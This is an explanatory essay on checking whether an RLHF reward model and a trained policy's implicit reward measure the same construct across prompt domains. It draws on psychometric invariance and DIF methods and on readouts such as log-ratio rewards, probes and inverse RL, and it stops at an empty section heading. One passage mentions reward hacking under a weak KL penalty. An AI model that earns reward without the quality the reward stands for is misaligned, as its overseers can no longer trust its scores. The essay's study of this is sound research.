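# Checking that a reward model and a policy's internal reward measure the same construct

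## Two reward scores and what it means for them to measure the same thing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, scores each response, and training adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. After training, a researcher can use the probabilities the language model gives to responses, or its internal activations, to estimate how it now ranks them. Each response then has two reward scores, one from the reward model and one inferred from the trained language model. The two scores can agree closely overall and still measure different things on some kinds of prompt.

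Psychometrics, the study of how tests and questionnaires measure people, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A depression questionnaire may work differently for speakers of one language than for most people who fill it in, and nobody will see that in the total scores. Psychometricians have methods for finding such groups. Researchers can use the same methods to look for kinds of prompts on which two reward scores diverge, though hardly anyone seems to have done so.

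### Where the two scores come from

RLHF starts from comparisons. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure: the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a human annotator looks at two of them and picks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model too, with a last layer that outputs a single number, and it learns to predict the annotators' picks. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the picks:

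P(response A beats response B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of response A. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the annotators' picks.

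This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the margin. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any of the predicted picks, so a score of 4 on a coding prompt and a score of 4 on a medical prompt need not represent the same quality.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model in training is the policy: for each prompt it is a probability distribution over possible responses. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well. A penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The whole aim fits on one line:

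maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The training reward is the score r(x, y) that the reward model gives to response y during this process.

The other score, the internal reward, is the ranking of responses that the trained policy's probabilities, activations or judgements imply. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it through a readout. A common readout is the log-ratio reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a reward that the policy fits implicitly. If training reached the exact optimum of the objective above, log-ratio margins would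 equal training margins on every prompt, so there would be no need to test whether the two scores agree.

Real training stops well short of that, and it does not cover every kind of prompt. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models in stages, describes leaving mathematics and competitive programming out of the RLHF stage because the reward model might be less reliable there than automatic checkers. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts in lowered performance on AIME25, a competition-mathematics benchmark, by 2%. The RLHF reward model never scores mathematical answers during this kind of training, so it has little influence on how the policy ranks them. The two rewards would probably diverge on such prompts sooner than elsewhere.

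### Constructs and indicators

Suppose two examiners mark the same pile of essays, and both want to measure how well each essay is argued. They cannot observe that quality directly, so they read the text and assign a mark. The quality is the construct, the unobserved property that a score is meant to measure. In a statistical model, it appears as a latent variable, a quantity the analyst infers from other quantities called indicators, which here are the marks. If the two sets of marks rise and fall together, the natural explanation is that they measure the same construct.

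Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard equation for one indicator:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the mark and ξ (xi) is the construct, which here is quality. The intercept α is the expected mark when ξ is zero, so a lenient examiner has a high intercept. The loading λ is how strongly the mark responds to quality, so an examiner who gives nearly everyone a B has a low loading. The last term, ε, is everything else that affects the mark, such as tiredness or bad handwriting.

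Suppose two examiners mark a pile containing history essays and a smaller number of laboratory reports. Both mark the history essays on their argument, but the second examiner marks the laboratory reports mostly on neatness. Their marks still correlate well over the whole pile because most of it is history.

For rewards, the essay becomes a pair of responses to one prompt, and the marks become the two margins. The subject becomes the domain, a group of prompts that the researcher defines before testing, such as coding, medical questions or requests that a model should refuse.

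### What a pooled correlation hides

Suppose 90% of the response pairs come from domains where the training margin and the internal margin correlate at 0.85. The other 10% come from a domain where they correlate at −0.20, so that the two scorers lean slightly towards opposite responses. If both margins average zero and have the same variance in every domain, the pooled correlation is simply the weighted average:

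0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.745

A correlation of 0.745 doesn't look alarming, because an even, somewhat noisy match across all domains would produce the same number. If the odd domain makes up only 2% of the pairs, the pooled correlation is 0.829, barely below the 0.85 of the healthy domains. Differences between the domains' average margins can raise the pooled correlation further. If the odd domain makes up 10% of the pairs and both margins average two standard deviations higher there than elsewhere, the pooled correlation rises to 0.81 because the gap between the domain averages now counts as agreement, although agreement inside the odd domain is as poor as before.

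Agreement between two sets of preferences can vary widely across datasets. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares human preferences with those of LLM judges, which are language models that pick the better of two responses. Humans and judges agreed roughly 70% of the time on a combined preference dataset, but only about 30% of the time on questions from two Reddit forums, one for academics and one for legal advice. The second figure is below the 50% expected by chance.

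The closest evidence on the two rewards themselves comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They trained policies against five known reward models, then reconstructed a reward from how each policy's responses differed from those of the untrained baseline. The reconstructed reward correlated with the training reward at 0.86 to 0.91, and on average both gave the higher score to the same response in 85.8% of pairs. The remaining pairs, about one in seven, hardly matter if they are near-ties scattered over all kinds of prompt. But the average would be the same if they were concentrated in one domain where the two rewards disagreed on every comparison.

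Beigi and colleagues warn that a reconstructed reward "can match on average yet differ in regions that most influence ...", so they add two checks. First, the top tenth of responses under one reward overlaps 89% to 93% with the top tenth under the other. Second, a new policy trained on the reconstructed reward wins 46% to 49% of comparisons against the original policy, where 50% would be an even match. Both results are good evidence of overall fidelity. But the body of the paper reports them only for each reward model as a whole, not by kind of prompt, so they can't show where the remaining disagreement lies.

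### Scale, shift and construct

When the two scores do differ in a domain, the difference can take three forms. A simple equation for the margins within a domain keeps them apart:

internal margin = a + b × training margin + noise

**A change of scale** is a different b. A training margin of one point might correspond to an internal margin of one point in coding but only half a point in medical questions. The same response still wins each medical comparison, but by a smaller internal margin. Some mismatch of units is normal. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found striking differences between reward models in the scale and range of their scores. A ratio that varies from one domain to another deserves more attention.

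**A constant shift** is a difference in the intercept a. Suppose that on medical questions the internal reward adds half a point to the more cautious response, whatever its quality. If the researcher always subtracts the bolder response's score from the more cautious one's, every internal margin in the domain rises by 0.5. Pairs with a clear winner keep the same winner, but where the training reward favoured the bolder response by 0.3, the internal reward now favours the more cautious one.

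**A different construct** cannot be corrected by any choice of a and b. For example, on requests that a model should refuse, the training reward might track how much harm a response could do, while the internal reward tracks how apologetic it sounds. The two margins would then be only weakly correlated. A weak correlation does not prove that the constructs differ, since a noisy readout also weakens it, so it is worth having more than one indicator of each reward.

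Strictly speaking, only the last of these is a difference of construct. Some of the psychometric literature applies a stricter test. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, treats equal loadings as the guarantee that a construct has the same meaning in every group, so a change of scale would put the meaning in doubt. But if all the loadings halve together, only the unit has changed. The score can fairly be said to have a different meaning when some loadings fall while others rise, because it is then a different mixture.

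Scale and shift still matter because they change what training does and which response wins. In RLHF, how far training moves the policy depends on the size of the reward relative to β. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators that covers the same training objective, explains that with a smaller β the policy moves further from its reference, loses diversity and becomes more prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without the quality it stands for. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so training moves the policy further in a domain with wide training margins. A shift can reverse the ranking of two responses with close scores, and such pairs are common when both responses come from the same policy.

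Multiplying one margin by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the correlation within a domain, so correlation is a poor way to detect either change. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LLM judges. One of the four judges it compared lacked the bias for response length that the other three had, and the paper warns that accuracy or correlation with human preferences can hide such differences.

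### Two ways to ask whether a score means the same everywhere

Measurement invariance is the condition that indicators relate to the construct in the same way in every group. Sühr and colleagues use Meredith's formal 1993 definition, which requires the distribution of scores at any given value of the construct to be the same in every group. An examiner whose marks are invariant gives a history essay and a laboratory report of equal quality the same mark on average. To test for invariance, analysts fit the equation for X in all groups together, force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal, and check whether the model still fits the data. Sometimes the groups differ even in which indicators go with which construct. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, gives two interpretations of that result: the groups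 have different constructs, or different items measure the construct in each group. In either case, comparing scores between groups makes no sense.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups in the response to one item, among cases at the same level of the construct. *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures* notes that working item by item lets the analyst locate a bias and address it. For rewards, the researcher takes coding pairs and medical pairs with the same training margin and compares their internal margins. A gap of constant size is uniform DIF and corresponds to the shift above. If the gap grows or shrinks with the training margin, as it would under a change of scale, the DIF is non-uniform. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning*, a study of a Saudi admission test, calls DIF a necessary but insufficient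 condition for bias, because bias also requires a theoretical explanation of the gap.

The two approaches address nearly the same question but treat the training reward differently. A DIF analysis that matches on the training margin uses the training reward as the standard and attributes any discrepancy to the internal reward. Invariance testing treats both rewards as fallible indicators of a construct that neither equals. This assumption is safer when the reward model may be what changes between domains, but it requires more indicators.

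### Why measurement comes before aggregation

RLHF aggregates at every stage, merging many annotators' choices into one reward model and the scores on many prompts into one training objective. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have the order wrong and should ask whether annotations measure preferences at all, and whether they measure the same preferences, before asking how to combine them. Their example is the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Averaging these annotators' ratings mixes three constructs under one label. Consistency checks will not catch this, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that differential item functioning (DIF) analysis and factor analysis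 across groups could.

Their own experiments instead test whether annotators agree with themselves. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. That figure shows how much an aggregate can depend on the quality of its measurements, but not how often annotators mean different things by the same word.

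One objection is that a richer statistical model, such as a Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for all this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the failures need different remedies, since answers with no opinion behind them should be removed and ambiguous questions should be rewritten. They also found that the inconsistency is directional, with the less consistent half of the annotators rating harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their reply is convincing about diagnosis, but they leave open whether filtering on such diagnostics produces a better reward model.

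*Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a related case with data from Malaysia, where 79% of prompts had more than one response that a majority of annotators supported. Picking a single winner discards that information. The study is small, with 20 participants and 107 prompts, and its percentage may not hold in other settings.

The same argument applies to scorers as to annotators. A correlation pooled over domains is also an aggregate, and its meaning is clear only if each score measures the same thing in every domain.

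### How far researchers have applied these methods

Most psychometric work on language models, which grew quickly in 2026, treats the model as the person taking the test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Dorner and colleagues gave a standard personality inventory to three language models in 2023. The models agreed both with statements and with their opposites, by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers lacked the five-factor pattern found in human answers. Sühr and colleagues explain that average scores would not reveal this because such inventories score some items in reverse. A model that gives the same answer to every item therefore scores near the middle of the scale, where human averages also lie.

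Other studies examine surveys and benchmarks. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) uses multi-group factor analysis, the usual tool of invariance testing, to compare survey answers simulated by a language model with those of real people. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses cross-lingual benchmarks to study whether item response theory, a family of statistical models for answers to single test questions, carries over from one language to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) is closer to RLHF. It covers 114 models, six of them reward models, and 20,986 items, many from benchmarks that test how well a model predicts preferences. It uses the models' results to audit the questions, not the reward models.

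A smaller group of studies treats the model as a rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits many-facet Rasch models separately to human and machine raters. In these models, a rating depends on the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same family of models to LLM evaluation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) builds the training reward itself from a psychometric model.

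Few researchers besides Beigi and colleagues have studied the internal reward. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text and then recovered a reward from each. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. Reducing toxicity was the only objective, so the experiments provide no comparison between domains.

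As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a policy's internal reward against its training reward for invariance or differential item functioning (DIF) across kinds of prompt. Beigi and colleagues had both scores for five reward models and could have started such a test by sorting their prompts by domain.

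## How to read a reward out of a trained policy

Unlike a reward model, a trained policy does not output a score for a response. It produces text, and a researcher with access to its weights can also see the probability it gave to each token and the activations that produced those probabilities. The best-known method for reading out a reward needs only the probabilities and follows from the training objective.

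### The log-ratio reward

Take one prompt x. Write π(y|x) for the policy's probability of response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's. For this prompt, the RLHF objective written out in full is

Σ π(y|x) × [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses and the log term gives the KL penalty. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model, so that responses with a high reward gain probability:

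π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, credit this solution to Rafailov and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to derive direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's own log-ratio, so it can train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

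Taking logs of π* and rearranging gives the log-ratio reward:

β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

At the optimum, the policy's internal reward, which is its scaled log-ratio against the reference model, equals the training reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute this constant exactly, because that would require summing over every possible response. But *The Principles of Diffusion Models* points out that it cancels when you compare two responses to the same prompt, so the difference in their internal rewards equals the difference in their training rewards.

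A single log-ratio reward, like a single training reward, cannot be compared across prompts, so comparisons between domains should use margins for both.

Suppose the policy gives response A a log-probability of −40 and response B −55, the reference model gives them −52 and −59, and β is 0.1.

- Response A: 0.1 × (−40 + 52) = 1.2
- Response B: 0.1 × (−55 + 59) = 0.4
- Log-ratio margin: 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8

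Training made response A about 160,000 times more likely and response B about 55 times more likely. If the policy is at the optimum, the reward model's margin for this pair must also be 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% chance that an annotator picks A.

The log-ratio margin measures what training changed, which can differ from what the policy now tends to write. Suppose the reference model had instead given A a log-probability of −60 and B one of −50. A reward margin of 0.8 adds 0.8/0.1 = 8 to the gap between them, moving it from −10 to −2. The optimal policy would still write B about seven times as often as A, even though A has the higher reward and the higher log-ratio.

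Yang and colleagues show that such pairs undermine the usual claim that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective. The two are equivalent only if, for every pair, the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the preferred response is greater than minus the reward margin divided by β. Where this fails, DPO can keep reducing its loss while the policy gives the rejected response more probability. The result matters less for comparing rewards, because the two margins are equal at the RLHF optimum whether or not the condition holds. However, the researcher must choose what to measure. The log-ratio margin estimates what the policy learned from the reward, while the plain difference in log-probability shows which response it is more likely to write. If these have opposite signs on a pair, the reference model's gap may have outweighed the effect of training, and the policy need not have learned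 a different reward.

### When the two margins come apart

No real policy reaches π*. If training stops early, log-ratio margins will usually be smaller than training margins. A uniform shortfall would be harmless because it changes the scale equally in every domain. But a domain that supplies 1% of the training prompts gets few updates, so its shortfall could be larger, and the researcher would see a scale difference that comes more from the training schedule than from the policy's internal reward.

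Yang and colleagues allow for incomplete training when they prove guarantees for their modified version of preference optimization. They assume only that the trained policy is close to the best available one in mean square over the pairs, and they note that this permits larger deviations on a few difficult pairs. Those pairs could all come from one domain. Their analysis also includes an error term for policies that cannot represent the target distribution, which they expect to be small in heavily overparameterised networks. This error deserves more attention when training adjusts only a small add-on to a frozen model, as with low-rank adapters.

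Training without a KL penalty (β = 0) causes a more serious problem. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and the log-ratio of every other response falls towards minus infinity. If training stops before that point, the log-ratios are still finite and their order may be informative. But there is no β to convert them into reward units, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to match the training margins. The researcher can use any positive constant in place of β, provided it is the same in every domain, but should treat only the ranking and relative sizes of the results as evidence.

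The right reference model for the log-ratio is the one used in the KL penalty. Developers often train in several stages, and a log-ratio against a checkpoint from before all of them includes the effects of every stage, not just RLHF.

Length is the easiest of these problems to overlook. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so small shifts add up. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 for reasons unrelated to quality. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward rises by 0.5 for a 500-token response and by 0.1 for a 100-token response, which gives the longer one a margin of 0.4. A domain whose pairs differ a lot in length would then appear to have a shift or a change of scale.

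In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study log-ratio rewards for mathematical reasoning. They observe that training on whole responses constrains only the sum, so many ways of dividing it among the tokens fit equally well, and an individual token's score may reflect formatting. They also note that the sum generally grows in magnitude with length, and they correct for this by dividing by length when scoring partial solutions. However, the equality derived above holds for the sum and not for the average. For comparing rewards, it therefore seems best to keep the sum as the main measure, record the difference in length for each pair, and repeat the analysis on pairs of similar length.

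Even in good conditions, a log-ratio tends to be less accurate at picking the preferred response than a reward model with its own scoring layer, so it is better to compare the log-ratio with other readouts.

### Probes on activations

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from a larger model's activations. The conclusions we can draw from a probe depend on where its labels come from.

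Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used RLHF to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They computed the training reward by looking up each word in VADER, a lexicon of words that people rated from −4 to +4, then adding the ratings, dividing by five and capping the result at ±10.

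Marks and colleagues then built triples of sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and ran them through the trained models. They recorded activations in the five layers that RLHF had changed most and used networks called sparse autoencoders to re-express them as a small number of active features. They labeled "great" with the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and "awful" with the negative of its distance from "okay". They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

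The predictions had the right sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. But Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.02 to 0.09, and only one of the three values differed significantly from zero. On two simpler tasks, with models trained by DPO, the probe only had to classify inputs as positive or negative, and it was right at least 99.8% of the time.

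That last figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the size of each label came from the same activations that the probe received as input, and its sign came from the researchers' own sorting of the examples. A probe could reproduce such labels from any language model that represents "great" and "awful" differently, even one that had never gone through RLHF. The rank correlation does test whether the probe recovers the graded training reward, and it is close to zero. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering word-level scores with a linear probe from unbalanced data, which is plausible but leaves the method unproven.

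The obvious fix is to take labels from outside the network, as *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) does with preference data. It subtracts the rejected response's last-token activation vector from the chosen response's in each pair, then trains a logistic regression probe on the differences. Each difference appears twice in the training data, once as it is and once with its sign and label reversed, so that the probe cannot rely on the absolute size of the activations. The probe's output already compares the two responses, so its log-odds can serve as an internal margin.

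*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a probe to predict the final reward, which is whether the answer is right, from the activations at each point in a response. It uses temporal difference learning, which pulls each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the actual reward. A probe trained to predict the final reward directly could rely only on fixed properties of the question, such as how hard it looks.

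If a researcher labels a probe's training data with the reward model's choices in every domain, the probe will agree with the reward model wherever the activations contain the necessary information, even if the policy never uses that information. It is safer to train the probe only on domains where the policy's behaviour clearly follows the training reward, then apply it unchanged to the others. This way, the training does not force the probe to agree with the reward model in those other domains, but poor transfer can have more than one cause. The researcher should also train and test a probe in the same way on the reference model, because whatever the probe can do there did not come from RLHF.

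### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain given behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which produces behaviour from a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem with only the reward missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the text with that token added.

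For each of their two small detoxified models, Joselowitz and colleagues paired non-toxic text from the RLHF-trained model with toxic text from the original model before RLHF. They trained a single linear layer on the original model's frozen representations to give the non-toxic text the higher reward, with a heavier penalty when it ranked a pair the wrong way round. They then used the recovered reward to train fresh models. For the 70-million-parameter model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after the original RLHF and 6.2% after training on the recovered reward. For the 410-million-parameter model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%.

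The original RLHF hardly reduced the larger model's toxicity, yet the reward recovered from that model classified toxic text more accurately than the one recovered from the smaller model. If this accuracy measured what a policy had learned from its training, we would expect the smaller model's reward to be more accurate. The larger model's representations probably already separate toxic from harmless text better, and the linear layer learns that distinction directly because the training pairs were built to contrast the two. High accuracy here is therefore weak evidence that the method has recovered a reward from the policy.

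Inverse reinforcement learning also has an older problem that *Learning from Failures* (2025) calls non-identifiability, meaning that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues saw this in their own results. They kept the reward from each of 60 training rounds, and eight of these classified toxicity about equally well but spread their scores differently. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others gave high rewards to harmless text. They regard the variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. However, it complicates comparisons between domains, because a change of scale in one domain may depend on which of the eight the researcher kept. *Learning from Failures* tries to narrow the range of possible rewards by giving extra weight to pairs that the current reward gets wrong.

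Beigi and colleagues use a method more closely linked to the log-ratio. They train a separate network to pick out the trained policy's response from among four baseline responses to the same prompt. Their derivation starts from the equation for π* given above, and the prompt constant cancels again. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the method would return the log-ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. It needs only samples of text, so it works on policies whose probabilities are hidden.

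The method also needs many pairs. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the rank correlation with the training reward from 0.79 to 0.89. A single network serves all prompts, so in a domain with few pairs it will probably rely on patterns from other domains. This could hide the local divergence that the researcher is looking for, which is a reason to collect a similar number of pairs from each domain.

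### A distribution over rewards instead of one

If many rewards fit the same behaviour, a sensible response is to estimate how many. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Again they pair a response from the RLHF-trained model with one from the model before RLHF. They represent each response by a vector of features φ, the average of a language model's frozen internal states over the text, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ. The probability that the trained model's response is the better one is then

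P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ))

where Δφ is the difference between the two feature vectors and α is a fixed constant. The weights θ start with a prior, a normal distribution centred on zero that favours no feature. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the pairs to give a posterior, a distribution over all the weightings that remain plausible. Bou and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution that treats the weights as independent. They also split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

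The result for each pair of responses is a margin with an uncertainty. Suppose the posterior for a medical pair has a mean margin of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability that the margin is positive is then only 79%, so if the reward model prefers the other response, that should hardly count as a disagreement.

In tests on detoxified models, uncertainty shrank and accuracy improved over successive rounds. A new model trained on the first round's average reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments and repeating itself. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did. The first round's result shows that a reward can separate two sets of responses and still be a bad description of what produced them.

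Other results deserve more caution. Bou and colleagues report that five rounds of updating produced a far tighter posterior than a single round, with a log-determinant of −897 against −196. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, so the gap must come from differences in the amount of data, or from the approximation and the extra optimisation steps. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a reward and the distance of the text from the training data, but in a linear model uncertainty grows with distance almost by construction. The uncertainty is still useful for flagging domains where the readout is extrapolating, but it cannot reveal that the linear form is wrong.

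The recovered reward ranked 73% of pairs correctly on a helpfulness dataset, and accuracy barely changed between a 1-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness is probably harder than toxicity to express as a weighted sum of averaged features, and most domains that a researcher would want to compare are more like helpfulness than toxicity.

### The policy's own judgements

A researcher can also show the policy a prompt and two responses, ask which is better, and read off the probability it gives to the token that names each one. The log-odds of that probability serve as the internal margin.

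In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared such judgements with the same model's log-ratio reward. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds on preferences taken from its own judgements. The judgements and the log-ratios gave different winners in 50%, 49% and 48% of the pairs the model had already trained on, and in 50%, 50% and 52% of new pairs, which is about the rate expected by chance.

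Inaccurate judgements explain this result better than two unrelated rewards within one model. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known labels, the model's judgements were right only about half the time, so they contained almost no information for the log-ratio to agree with. A stronger version of the model reached about 60%. When the judgement and the log-ratio agreed, accuracy was higher than for either alone, as expected from two noisy measures of the same thing. Current models judge far better than this one, so its near-chance accuracy is not typical, but it does show that a researcher should check a policy's judgements against known answers before using them as a readout.

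Judgements also depend on the prompt's wording and on which response comes first. Zhou and colleagues used two templates with the responses in both orders, averaged the four answers, and subtracted a small amount for length because the model favoured longer responses. They then trained the model to make its judgements and log-ratios consistent, which improved its performance. A researcher who wants to measure the internal reward should skip this training, because comparing the two readouts is informative only if they haven't been trained to agree.

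A more basic limit is that judging and writing are different tasks. A policy may pick the blunt answer when asked to compare and still write the cautious one. In that case, the policy's log-ratio reflects what training made it more likely to write, rather than which answer it judges better.

### Is there an internal reward to find?

All of these methods return numbers, whatever the policy is like inside. On a deflationary view, a policy has only tendencies to write some responses more often than others, and a reward function summarises them compactly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) notes that every language model defines an implicit reward through its log-probabilities. Even a model trained without any reward, by copying another chatbot's answers, has one, so a log-ratio reward is not evidence of a goal. Non-identifiability also supports the deflationary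 view, because if infinitely many rewards fit the behaviour, it is hard to say that the policy contains a particular one. Beigi and colleagues accept this and look only for an objective that explains how the policy's behaviour shifted, not for the exact reward that trained it.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, ran 300 synthetic conversations through Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. In each conversation, an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 in reply. In the first paragraph after the assistant has found the rule, they subtracted the model's average activations before the dash from those after it. The resulting direction also separated "before" from "after" for 25 rules not used to build it, scoring above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

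The same direction also worked outside the game. On competition mathematics, activation along it was higher when the model called its own answer correct, and on 225 programming problems it was usually higher for correct code than for damaged versions. Pushing the activations along the direction made the model backtrack less in its reasoning, and pushing them the other way made it backtrack more. This experiment shows that the model's behaviour depends on the information, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* also reports a small group of neurons whose activity encodes how much reward the model can expect.

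Preference training also shifts the signal. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to choose one particular word from a list. Each copy's preferred word had the highest value in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. When they told 20 of these copies to use their preferred word in variable names, the copies wrote code with fewer comments, as a more confident model would.

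This is good evidence that the model keeps an internal estimate of how well things are going. It is less clear whether the model also has an internal reward, meaning a ranking of responses. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as confidence in the current course rather than desirability. Raising an option's value in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often. Even after training, the preferred word did not come out highest in almost two thirds of trials, so the copies probably choose it mostly for other reasons. Experiments that give a model contrasting beliefs about what its grader wants provide more direct evidence, and they belong with the methods for explaining a flagged domain.

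Testing for divergence requires a ranking stable enough for different readouts to recover, whether we call the underlying pattern a goal or a disposition. If several readouts agree with each other on medical questions but disagree with the reward model, the policy has diverged from its training reward there. If the readouts disagree with each other, the policy may have no single internal ranking in that domain to compare with the reward model's. The distinction between a goal and a disposition matters more for predicting behavior, since a goal should carry over to unfamiliar situations more reliably than a collection of habits.

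### Choosing readouts

| Readout | What it needs | What it identifies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Response log-probabilities from the policy and its reference model; β | What training made more likely, up to a constant for each prompt | Incomplete training, no KL penalty, wrong reference model, length |
| Probe | Activations; labels from outside the network | Information about reward in the activations | Circular labels; finds information that the policy never uses |
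| Inverse reinforcement learning | Many responses from the policy and its baseline | One of many rewards that explain the change in behaviour | Non-identifiability; smooths over small domains |
| Bayesian version | The same responses, plus fixed features | A range of plausible rewards, with an uncertainty for each margin | Too confident if the reward is not linear in the features |
| Own judgement | Answers to comparison prompts, ideally with token probabilities | What the policy endorses when asked | Weak judging ability; sensitivity to wording, order and length |

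A study should use at least three readouts, because a weak correlation between two doesn't show which one is noisy. If the readouts' errors are independent, the correlations among three are enough to determine how noisy each one is. Suppose the log-ratio correlates at 0.72 with a probe and at 0.63 with the policy's judgements, and the probe and the judgements correlate at 0.56. The only positive loadings on a shared construct that reproduce all three correlations are 0.9 for the log-ratio, 0.8 for the probe and 0.7 for the judgements (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72).

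Agreement between readouts is better evidence when their errors are independent, but that independence is hard to achieve. The log-ratio and the contrastive method of Beigi and colleagues estimate the same ratio of probabilities, so an accident of training that distorts one will distort the other, and using both adds little evidence. The log-ratio, a probe with external labels and the policy's own judgements make a better set because they rely on different information. All three can still score longer responses higher, so researchers should check each one against response length before treating their agreement as evidence.

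## Choosing the domains and the response pairs

A readout turns any pair of responses into an internal margin, so the next decision is which prompts and responses to score. Researchers should write down their domains before they compute any internal margins. If they first sort a few thousand pairs by how much the two rewards disagree, they can find a group of similar prompts near the top and call it a domain, even if the disagreements are pure noise.

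### Drawing the boundaries

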